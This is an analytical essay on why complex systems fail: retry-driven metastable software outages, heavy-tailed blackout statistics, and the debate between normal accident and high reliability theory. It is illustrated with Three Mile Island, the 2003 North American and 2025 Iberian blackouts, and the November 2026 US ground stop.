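A software system can stay down even though every part of it works. A temporary shock, such as a surge in traffic, overloads the system, and its own reaction keeps it overloaded after the shock has passed. Bronson and colleagues called this a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021).

The usual cause is the retry, in which a program that gets no answer sends its request again. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients repeat requests that go unanswered for four steps. After a small surge, the queue drains and service returns to normal, but after a large one, retries keep the queue growing even when new requests have fallen back to 30 per step.

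If the server answers requests in order of arrival, a backlog of about 140 takes four steps to clear. A new request then waits more than four steps, so its client sends it a second time. The server now receives 60 requests per step instead of 30 and falls further behind. Soon clients are sending third copies, and the server spends most of its time answering requests it has already answered.

It is reasonable for a client to retry when a message gets lost, and for a server to answer whatever it receives. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination, because the steps each component takes to stabilize itself after a shock destabilize the other. This is a clear case of failure caused by interaction rather than by size or a broken part. One simple fix is for the server to answer original requests before repeats, since the 30 new ones always fit within its capacity of 35.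 Another is for clients to wait longer after each failed attempt.

Caches, which keep copies of frequent answers so that a database doesn't have to look them up again, can cause the same trouble. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. Requests then time out before the answers come back, so the cache doesn't refill.

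Huang and colleagues also worked out how much load a system can safely carry. Leaving aside effects that reduce capacity, its normal load must stay below its normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which its reactions can multiply the work. If clients retry at most twice, the work can at most triple, so a service running below a third of its capacity will always recover once the trigger is gone. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. Running below a third of capacity means paying for mostly idle equipment, so operators usually accept some risk.

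"Metastable Failures in the Wild" covers 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. In a metastable failure, feedback keeps the system from recovering even after the original trigger is fixed. Retries, in which software resends failed requests, sustained more than half of the failures, and in more than half, engineers had to cut the load to recover. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade were metastable. The sample comes from public reports of severe incidents, often short on detail, so it can't be used to estimate how common such failures are overall.

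In 2021 Bronson and colleagues wrote that protecting systems against metastable failures nobody had yet identified was an open problem. Engineers have since made some progress. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulators and emulators to predict when a service is vulnerable, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simpler model for the same purpose. Farahbakhsh and colleagues went further by redesigning the software that manages servers for a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. They proved that the redesigned software recovers from a defined class of shocks, and they didn't need to know in advance which fault a shock would expose. They call their method "a modest first step".

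### Why blackouts vary so much in size

In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) analysed 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and found that the frequency of blackouts falls only slowly as their size increases, a pattern called a heavy tail. If power lines failed independently, very large blackouts would practically never happen. Roughly half of the blackouts were related to weather, which can knock out many lines at once, but excluding these hardly changed the pattern.

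A longer record gave a similar result. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) reports that the number of blackouts above a given size roughly halves each time that size doubles. The table gives the paper's figures for the western grid, scaled to 200 years. The last column shows the numbers we would see if they kept falling by the same proportion with every extra 500 megawatts, as they would with an exponential tail.

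| Power lost | Blackouts in 200 years, from the record | Blackouts in 200 years, with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 MW | 441 | 441 |
| Over 1,000 MW | 243 | 243 |
| Over 5,000 MW | 45 | 2 |
| Over 10,000 MW | 18 | 0.005 |

A blackout of more than 10,000 megawatts happens about once in 11 years. If blackout sizes followed an exponential tail, one that large would be expected less than once in 30,000 years. Large blackouts also account for most of the harm. Carreras and colleagues estimated that blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carry about 12 times as much risk (probability multiplied by cost) as those between 100 and 1,000. The ratio is uncertain, because it drops to under three if cost rises only in proportion to the power lost, but large blackouts carry more risk in both cases.

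The heavy tail of blackout sizes makes trends hard to detect. Carreras and colleagues calculated that the average blackout size in a single year would fall within 500 megawatts of the true average only 15% of the time. If blackouts above 10,000 megawatts became twice as common, twenty years of records would contain about four instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A grid could therefore become considerably more dangerous or safer long before the change was clear from the records.

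Carreras and colleagues explained the tail by self-organised criticality, a theory that physicists often illustrate with a pile of sand. As grains fall on the pile, its slope steepens until some slide off in an avalanche. The pile stays close to the steepest slope it can hold, where the next grain may move a few others or set off a huge slide. On a power grid, demand grew by about 2% a year and used up the spare capacity. After each blackout, engineers strengthened the parts involved, and then demand caught up again. *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2004) describes a simulation of the grid that includes these forces. If the theory is right, the grid drifts back towards the point where a small failure can set off a large blackout, however often engineers improve it, and measures against small blackouts can make large ones more likely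 later.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the heavy tail. Weron and Simonsen (2006), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, questioned the theory because they found that blackouts varied with the seasons and that the gaps between them did not follow the pattern reported earlier. Carreras and colleagues replied in 2016 that the gaps reflect when triggers such as storms occur, not how the grid responds to them. That seems right, but their own longer record also weakened their case. If a grid organises itself in this way, past blackouts should affect later ones. Carreras and colleagues found mild signs of this effect in the eastern grid and inconclusive signs in the western.

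In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed a rival explanation, which they called highly optimised tolerance. Designers have a limited budget for protection and spend it where they expect trouble. Suppose a utility can afford to reinforce ten lines and chooses the ten that fail most often. Faults on those lines then stay small, and the large blackouts start where the utility spent little. Carlson and Doyle showed that optimising a design in this way can also produce a heavy tail. Carreras and colleagues report that two other researchers later fitted a version of the theory to the North American blackouts, and that the fit improved when they allowed for some misplaced spending.

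Both theories predict heavy tails, so the sizes of blackouts cannot show which is right, and both processes could be at work in the same grid. The sandpile theory implies that new capacity brings only temporary relief unless something stops demand from using it up, while Carlson and Doyle's implies that the grid's safety depends on how complete its designers' list of expected faults is. Manheim makes a similar point about data centres, where engineers plan for broken disks and failed machines and then trim the number of backups to the minimum that those faults require, which removes slack that might have absorbed a fault nobody had listed.

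## Whether complexity makes accidents inevitable

Most network models leave out operators' attempts to stop a failure from spreading. Charles Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, operators will eventually fail to prevent a serious accident, however good the equipment, training and management. He called this a normal accident because it comes from the structure of the system, not because it happens often.

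Premise 2 speaks only of cascades becoming more likely or larger, so it could survive even if Perrow's theory turned out to be wrong.

### Perrow's argument

Perrow reasons roughly as follows:

1. Any part of a system can fail, including its procedures, its operators and its safety devices.
2. In a complex system, two or more small failures sometimes combine in a way that no designer or instructor anticipated.
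3. The operators cannot make sense of the combination at first, and tight coupling lets it spread before they do.
4. No amount of care removes every such combination, so in the end one of them causes an accident.

The opposite of a complex system, in this theory, is a linear one. A fault in the middle of an assembly line does not interact in any surprising way with a fault near the end. A chemical plant, on the other hand, may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so trouble in the first can upset the second. Perrow drew a chart with linear and complex systems along one axis and loose and tight coupling along the other:

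| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Normal accidents occur in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part quickly affects others. If such an accident could kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow wanted the system's owners to redesign it, shrink it or give it up.

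Part of this pessimism comes from a conflict over who should be in charge. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. If the system is also complex, it needs local control too, because only the operators on the spot are likely to understand an odd combination of small faults. Suppose an operator at a chemical plant notices a strange temperature and wants to close a valve. The operator may be the only person who understands the reading, but closing the valve could cut off the supply to three other units within a minute. Perrow thought it was difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be both centralised and decentralised, and found that risky systems mostly erred towards central control.

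The other difficulty is that each safety device is also a part that can fail. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted. Engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). Backups can also change how people behave. Workers may check less carefully if they know someone else will check too, and managers may run a plant harder because it has backup equipment.

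Safety devices can still do more good than harm overall. Suppose a plant would lose its cooling once every 100 years, and a new device prevents nine out of ten of these failures but causes one of its own every 500 years. The plant would then lose cooling about once every 333 years. If the device caused a failure every 50 years, the plant would lose cooling more often than it did without the device. The theory explains why engineers should estimate both how many failures a device will prevent and how many it will cause, but it doesn't predict which number will be larger.

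### Three Mile Island

Perrow's central case is the accident on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which he analysed in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). It went roughly like this:

1. A faulty valve let water into equipment that purified the plant's feedwater, and the main feedwater pumps stopped. These pumps supplied the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor.
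2. Backup pumps started, but after a routine test somebody had left two valves closed, so their water did not get through. Generators of this design could boil dry in two or three minutes.
3. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as it should. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped.
4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve was closed. In fact the light showed only what signal the valve had received.
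5. Emergency pumps began to inject water. The instruments showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, so the operators feared it would fill completely and cut the injection back.
6. Steam in the core had made that reading misleading, and the core had no water gauge of its own. It overheated, and more than half of it melted.
7. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was wrong, and the operators shut off the leak.

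Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. They followed their training, which made things worse. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off. Reason magazine's *Who Caused Three Mile Island?* adds that maintenance tags hanging on the control panel were big enough to hide other parts of it.

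The sociologist Andrew Hopkins rejects this reading. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) argues that management failures explain the accident, especially failures to pass on information. Much evidence supports this. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the injection of cooling water. That reactor was running at only 9% of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, then wrote a memo proposing to warn every plant with this equipment. The memo moved slowly through the company, and discussion of it ended with an ambiguous remark at a water cooler. A second engineer, at another utility, had described much the same sequence of events in a report that reached the regulator in November 1977.

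Perrow knew all this and drew a different lesson. Plants sent the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and the two that mattered stood out only afterwards. Experts at Babcock & Wilcox also disagreed about the advice, since some shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressuriser. After the accident the company told operators to keep the injection running. Several months later this proved dangerous at another plant, and the company returned to something close to its old instruction.

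Perrow argues persuasively that the operators at Three Mile Island had to make decisions before they could know what kind of accident they were in. But Hopkins is more convincing that someone could have foreseen the accident, because an almost identical one had already happened and an engineer investigating it had asked for a warning. Three Mile Island is good evidence that small failures can combine and baffle trained people, but it gives little support to the claim that nobody could have prevented it.

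### Organisations that rarely fail

In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that do dangerous work but have few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), they accepted that the case for normal accidents looked well grounded, but wanted to explain the exceptions. Their most extreme example was flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The crews perform very well, even though they are young and mostly inexperienced and a ship replaces half its officers every year.

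In *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, La Porte and Consolini (1991) added air traffic control and a Californian electricity company, and asked how all three could be far more reliable than theories of organisation predicted. The answer became known as high reliability theory. Leaders of these organisations give safety the same priority as performance, train people constantly, and have several people check the same task. The psychologist Karl Weick argued that where a single error could be catastrophic, people can learn from stories, simulations and imagined accidents instead of from trial and error.

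The theory also holds that organisations can resolve Perrow's conflict over control by moving authority as conditions change. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from this school, describes organisations that had different lines of authority for normal, busy and emergency periods. On an aircraft carrier, the navy's chain of command applies, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

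The carriers' safety record is hard to interpret. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These figures cover all naval aircraft and are not adjusted for how much they flew. By 2015 the navy had also brought in angled flight decks and better landing aids. Roberts suggested that an organisation counts as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would pass this test, and that the accident rate for carrier landings is fairly high.

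They also doubt that the Berkeley group studied the right kind of system. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, follow strict rules for handing over aircraft, and keep them far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a flight. The sailor who may abort a landing may not order one, and so is free to act only on the side of caution. These are all forms of loose coupling, and Perrow likewise thought that separation rules had loosened the coupling of air traffic control. The Berkeley studies may therefore explain how to run a system that has slack, but they do not show that good management can make up for a lack of it.

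### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because few organisations have had stronger reasons to avoid accidents or more money to spend on preventing them, and no accident had set off a nuclear explosion or a war.

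In one of Sagan's cases, the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland as a backup, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If the bomber had hit the radar, or if a bomb had gone off, the accident could have looked like an attack.

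Perrow writes that Sagan applied both theories to each incident and found high reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and people often failed to learn from accidents or learned the wrong lesson. Sagan blamed this partly on the limits of human reasoning under uncertainty and partly on the interests of rival groups within the military, which did not always put safety first.

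The result is strong evidence against the idea that important organisations learn reliably from their mistakes. It supports the claim that accidents are inevitable less clearly, because the disaster that both theories were about never happened. Believers in high reliability can credit the safeguards for this, while Perrow's supporters can credit luck, so a list of near misses is consistent with either view.

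### What the critics dispute

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that the theory covers very few accidents and that its concepts are too vague to determine which ones. He also thinks later versions that added power and group interests replaced the theory instead of extending it. In *Issues in safety science*, he goes further and argues that the theory fails to explain any real accident. He also finds no clear examples of high-reliability organisations in that article.

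The more damaging criticism is that the theory is vague. If a complex system runs safely for decades, a defender can decide that its coupling must have been loose, and then no safety record could count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring systems for complexity and coupling before looking at their accidents. Perrow cites a 1999 study of chemical plants by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured both properties and supported the theory. However, the study covered only one industry, which is limited evidence for a claim about all technology.

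Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, disputes that complexity makes accidents inevitable. With Dulac and Marais, she argues that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Other remedies often make the system simpler. Designers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, loosen the links between parts, or use plugs that fit only the right socket, which prevent wiring errors without adding anything to monitor.

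They also point out that an accident can happen without a failed part. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced false signals that the software interpreted as a landing, so it shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both worked as designed. Interactions can therefore cause a wider range of accidents than those that start with a failed part, which supports premise 2. But a rule that made the software ignore the leg signals until the craft was close to the ground would have prevented the crash while adding almost no complexity.

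Perrow conceded that failures of single components are vastly more common than normal accidents, and that people could have avoided most of the famous disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He also recommended loosening coupling, for instance by moving pools of spent nuclear fuel away from reactors, so he and Leveson disagree less than it first appears. Many computers could not handle the date change in 2000, but the failures stayed isolated. This changed Perrow's mind, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He still held that his theory applied to single systems such as a plant or an aircraft.

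Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observes that the arguments on both sides have hardly changed over the years. One reason may be the word "inevitable". Any plant, simple or complex, with a fixed yearly chance of an accident will almost certainly have one given enough years. If that chance is one in 10,000 per plant, a fleet of 400 plants has a 63% chance of at least one accident in 25 years. If it is one in a million, the fleet's chance is 1%. An accident is "inevitable" in the long run at either rate, but only the higher rate should worry a government much, so what matters is how high the rate is and whether complexity raises it.

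### The airline safety record

Airlines are the best test case because they have flown more flights in increasingly complex aircraft and have counted the accidents. Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, according to Boeing figures quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, reported in July 2026 that scheduled airlines had four fatal accidents in about 38 million flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million. At the 1959 rate, those flights would have had more than 1,300 fatal accidents.

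Fatal accidents are so rare that a single year's figures prove little. ICAO counted ten in 2024. In 2025 accidents fell, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. But the fatal accident rate has fallen over longer periods too. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, puts it at one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the last two decades and shows that jet departures rose by 22% while the number of fatal accidents fell by about half.

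Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) breaks down the accident rate by aircraft generation, using the latest ten-year average available for each.

| Generation | In service from | Main additions | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More integrated autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
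| 4 | 1988 | Computers between the pilot's controls and the wings | 0.04 |

Some of this improvement came from better training and regulation rather than from the aircraft. But the third and fourth generations have flown during the same years, and the newer one's rate is still about a third of the older one's. Older aircraft may go to poorer airlines or to cargo work, and Airbus, which makes most of the fourth generation, has a commercial interest in the comparison. The averages exclude the crash that killed 260 people because investigators have not yet determined its cause, but including it would add less than 0.01.

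Trends in particular types of accident are stronger evidence, because the accidents that complicated safety equipment was meant to prevent became much rarer after engineers added it. Crashes into the ground by aircraft under full control fell by 87% between the second generation of aircraft and the third, which introduced terrain warnings. Fatal losses of control fell by 91% between the third generation and the fourth, whose computers stop a pilot from exceeding the aircraft's limits. Perrow had written that the growth of air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis". By ICAO's figures, catastrophic accidents have not been that frequent in either of the last two years.

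The record does not refute premise 2, because airlines added complexity inside the aircraft while keeping the coupling between aircraft loose. One crash rarely causes another. If controllers lose a system, they can keep flights on the ground, as they did in the 2026 US ground stop. Grounding flights is safe but very disruptive, and accident rates do not measure the disruption, so crashes could fall while cascading delays rise.

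### Whether software has the same conditions

Aircraft depend heavily on software, so a system can rely on software and still be safe. The aviation industry builds, changes and investigates its software differently from companies that run commercial services. Regulators must approve an airliner before it carries passengers, and they must also approve major changes to it. A software company may change a commercial service many times a day without needing permission.

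Aviation also has a more general requirement to investigate failures than software does. An international treaty obliges states to investigate airline accidents so that all airlines can learn from them, though IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the required reports for 2019–2023, ranging from 81% in the former Soviet region to 19% in Africa. In software, some laws require banks and other essential services to report serious incidents, but for most outages the company whose system failed decides what to publish.

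Airlines also get many chances to learn from problems. With 38 million similar flights a year, a one-in-a-million problem occurs dozens of times, usually without killing anyone, and investigators can fix it. A cloud company may have only a few dozen large groups of data centres, each unusual in some way, and a defect in shared code can reach them all before anyone has learned from the first failure.

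Software has advantages over aviation because engineers can test a change on 1% of users and undo it in minutes if it goes wrong. Companies that release changes in stages and keep their regions independent have copied much of what loosened the coupling in aviation. But whether they do this depends on competition and cost, while airlines have little choice.

### The version of the premise that survives

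Complexity tends to make accidents more likely, but not inevitable. With the same care, slack and experience, a system with more interactions and tighter coupling is more likely to fail in ways nobody planned for, and its worst failures are likely to be larger. The evidence for this comes from the mechanisms in the network models, cases such as Three Mile Island, and a little direct measurement. The airlines show that enough effort can outweigh the tendency, at least where accidents are separate and investigators can study them one by one.

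The effect of complexity is hardest to outweigh for rare, large failures, because people have so few of them to learn from. Perrow observed that hundreds of chemical plants could have had a disaster like the one at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, but only one did. A leak becomes a catastrophe only if the wind and the time of day are both unfavorable and the people nearby get no warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as bad. People who looked only at disasters would have seen nothing wrong at those plants.

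## Failures in power grids and air traffic control

Governments and grid operators investigate their largest failures closely, so their findings can be used to judge whether accumulated complexity caused each one. It did so only if several individually harmless conditions combined in a way that the people in charge could not readily foresee, in a system whose parts had been added over time for separate reasons. The answer differs among the North American blackout of 2003, the Iberian blackout of 2025 and the US ground stop of November 2026.

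### The North American blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power, some of them for up to four days. A joint US and Canadian task force traced the blackout to northern Ohio in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The utility there was FirstEnergy, and a regional body called MISO had the job of spotting trouble that a utility missed. Events went roughly like this:

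1. At 12:15, bad data upset the software that MISO used to calculate the state of the grid. An analyst fixed the problem, forgot to switch the program's automatic runs back on, and went to lunch.
2. At 13:31, a large generating unit near Cleveland shut down.
3. At 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software froze without any sign that it had stopped.
4. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees, one after another, and shut off.
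5. Their power moved to smaller lines, sixteen of which eventually failed.
6. Just before 16:06, a protective device on another high-voltage line reacted to the heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit, and disconnected the line.
7. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units had shut down and the grid had lost 61,800 megawatts of demand.

Power lines sag as they heat up, and a line that touches a tree short-circuits. The three lines were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated load at the time, but they still touched trees because the trees were too tall.

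The alarm software froze because of a race condition, a defect that causes trouble only when two processes act at nearly the same moment. For example, two people who reserve the last seat on a flight at the same instant may both get a ticket if the booking program doesn't make one wait for the other. Kevin Poulsen reported in *Tracking the Blackout Bug* (2004) that two processes in FirstEnergy's system had written to the same data at once, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. General Electric, which supplied the software, said the program had run for more than three million hours without triggering the defect.

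FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly shut off, but the operators had seen no alarm for it. The server that ran the alarms then failed, and so did the backup server that took over the same stalled program. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 but didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. An operator told the computer staff that something was badly wrong at about 15:42, by which time all three lines were out.

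The task force concluded that from about 15:46 only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and that even this may have been too late. Nobody tried this cut, which would have been about 2% of what the grid went on to lose.

The blackout only partly meets the condition about combination. The software defect had been harmless for years, and with working alarms the operators would have had an hour to respond after the first line touched a tree. But overgrown trees under a power line are a hazard on their own, and this one was easy to foresee because two large blackouts in the western United States in 1996 had involved lines touching trees. The task force found that FirstEnergy and MISO had broken several of the industry's reliability rules, which were voluntary at the time. There is also little sign of accumulation, since the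 trees had simply grown.

So the blackout began mainly through neglect, and the same neglect would have shut off the same lines on a much simpler grid. But in the last seven minutes, devices that each protected one line or generator disconnected equipment across eight states and Ontario, faster than any operator could follow. This rapid spread supports premise 2, though it was due more to tight coupling than to complexity.

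### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up an expert panel, which published a factual report in October 2025 and its final report in 2026.

The panel's explanation centres on voltage, which has to stay within limits on a grid much as pressure does in a water pipe. Long lines that carry little power tend to push it up. Power plants can pull it down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing any work. Devices called shunt reactors do the same. On the day of the blackout:

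1. From 12:03, and again from 12:19, power and voltage swung up and down for several minutes. Operators calmed the swings by reducing Spain's exports to France and switching in extra lines. Both steps left the lines more lightly loaded, which tended to raise the voltage.
2. Soon after 12:32 the voltage rose quickly, and small wind and solar plants began to disconnect.
3. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. The plants behind it had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss pushed the voltage up further.
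4. About twenty seconds later, plants around Badajoz and then in several other provinces disconnected too, bringing the total to about 2,000 megawatts.
5. The loss of generation made the grid's frequency fall. Automatic devices responded by cutting off customers, which left the lines carrying even less.
6. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France disconnected, and three seconds later both countries' grids had collapsed.

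Only 27 seconds passed between the loss at Granada and the collapse, so by then nobody could have done anything by hand.

The panel described many interacting factors rather than a single cause, including the swings, the rapid disconnections and gaps in voltage control. Spanish rules had wind and solar plants keep a fixed ratio of reactive to useful power, so they did not respond to voltage changes. Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, expected of them. The operator's staff switched the shunt reactors by hand, which was too slow for such a fast rise in voltage. Spain also let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while most of continental Europe stops at 420. That left little room below 440, the level at which plants could disconnect to protect themselves. The Granada transformer disconnected while the 400-kilovolt grid was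 still within its limits, because the voltage on the plants' side was too high.

Nobody had planned for a cascade driven by rising voltage, which had never before been part of a blackout in continental Europe. The automatic defences in both countries worked as intended, but their designers had mainly been thinking of a grid that is short of power, where cutting off customers helps. When voltage is already too high, cutting off customers raises it further.

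The Spanish blackout comes closest to a failure of accumulated complexity. Spain had run for years with the fixed ratios, the manual switching and the high voltage limit, and none of them had caused a blackout. They had arrived separately as the country added solar and wind plants under rules written when large conventional plants did most of the voltage control. Even the operators' response to the swings was reasonable, but it made the voltage problem worse.

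The condition about foresight fits least well, because people knew about parts of the danger. Two months before the blackout, Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, had warned investors that renewable plants without the right technical capabilities might disconnect and disrupt supply. On 22 April, Spain's transport minister blamed excess voltage on the grid for stopping high-speed trains. The Spanish regulator had already been considering rules to let wind and solar plants help control voltage, and approved them in June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. Engineers could have foreseen a voltage problem, and some did. The collapse of two national grids in under half a minute was much harder to foresee, so the condition seems to have been mostly met.

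### The US ground stop of November 2026

The third case is still under investigation. On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures across the country for four and three-quarter hours. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The failure was in the network that carries radar data and radio calls to air traffic controllers. The contractor L3Harris has operated it since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). Much of the network uses time-division multiplexing, an old method that gives each connection its own fixed time slot on a line. Newer networks break data into packets that share the line. L3Harris is gradually replacing copper lines with fibre, and in the meantime some of its devices have to translate between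 the two methods.

NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, described the start of the failure to a House committee on 1 December. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the agency's account of the later steps.

1. On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried to install a new device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
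2. The technician came back on 13 November. The main fibre line had a fault that the technician didn't know about, and it kept the device from configuring properly. The technician forced the change through.
3. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line, and connection attempts flooded the network at a rate of about 1,000 every four to five seconds.
4. Radar feeds and radio links became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft en route. At about 3:30 pm Eastern time the FAA stopped departures.
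5. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, which was also sending too much. The network settled, and flights resumed at 8:15 pm.

A thousand attempts in four to five seconds is 200 to 250 a second, which is low for a commercial website but was enough to destabilise the old equipment. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that controllers had trouble on their backup lines as well as their primary ones. The network recovered once L3Harris cut off the two sources of the flood, so this was not a metastable failure, which would have continued without them.

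The parties disagree about what made the messages multiply. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says became worse after a circuit changed from copper to fibre. It has asked a router manufacturer to modify its software, but it did not name the manufacturer or the two types, as Hanson (2026) pointed out in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The FAA says it was replacing old Cisco routers with devices from Juniper, a company owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). In *L3Harris Technologies*, Burke (2026) reported HPE's response that its device had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it, and that HPE does not make the router whose software L3Harris wants modified. Cisco declined to comment.

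Government officials gave two more accounts at the December hearings. Bedford told the House committee that a bad installation on a faulty fibre line had exposed a "design flaw", which neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". The next day Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate panel that the equipment was not defective. *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Duffy called it the vendor's error, blaming how L3Harris had configured the router and placed it in the network. ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) notes that the two accounts differ, though both could be true. The fibre fault may explain why the device would not configure, and the forced configuration may have created what Duffy called a "loop of data".

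The FAA's repair is consistent with a loop. The agency switched off a broadcast function on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 similar ones. A broadcast message goes to every device on a network. If the connections form a loop, devices can keep passing on copies of the same message until the copies crowd out other traffic.

Each of these accounts suits the organisation that gives it. In November the FAA attributed the instability to its old network and said its modernisation work was not to blame, while the government raised its request to Congress for air traffic control from $30 billion to $50 billion. Two weeks later Bedford testified that the trouble had started with a device that L3Harris was installing as part of that modernisation. According to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), Duffy has asked the department's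 inspector general to investigate how L3Harris tested, installed and monitored the equipment. He also said L3Harris had not handed over its logs, which the company disputes. Any verdict on the cause is provisional until the inspector general or another independent party has examined those logs.

If Bedford is right about the three elements, the ground stop meets the condition about combination. The main evidence that the new devices were harmless alone is that L3Harris had completed 68 similar installations without trouble. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because even if each installation had a 1% chance of causing a flood, there would be an even chance of completing 68 without one. The Associated Press also reports that a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had "acted up". If the same flaw caused that, the combination was not so rare.

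On the present evidence, the ground stop does not clearly meet the condition about foresight. Bedford told Congress that the outcome was a surprise, and plausibly nobody had predicted this particular flood, but the kind of mistake was familiar. Funk (2026) reports in *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* that in 2009 a technician from Harris, as the company was then called, delayed 820 flights by setting up a router wrongly while installing fibre for the FAA. The failed attempt on 21 October was a more direct warning, and it left three weeks to test the line.

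It does meet the condition about accumulation. Bedford called the network a "patchwork", with copper and fibre, old and new routers, and devices to translate between them. By Bedford's figures, the FAA has finished 3,700 conversions from copper to fibre and has 1,500 to go. If one conversion in 3,700 stops the country's flights, and nothing had changed since November, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the remaining conversions would do it again. Switching off the broadcast function should lower that chance, at least for this kind of failure.

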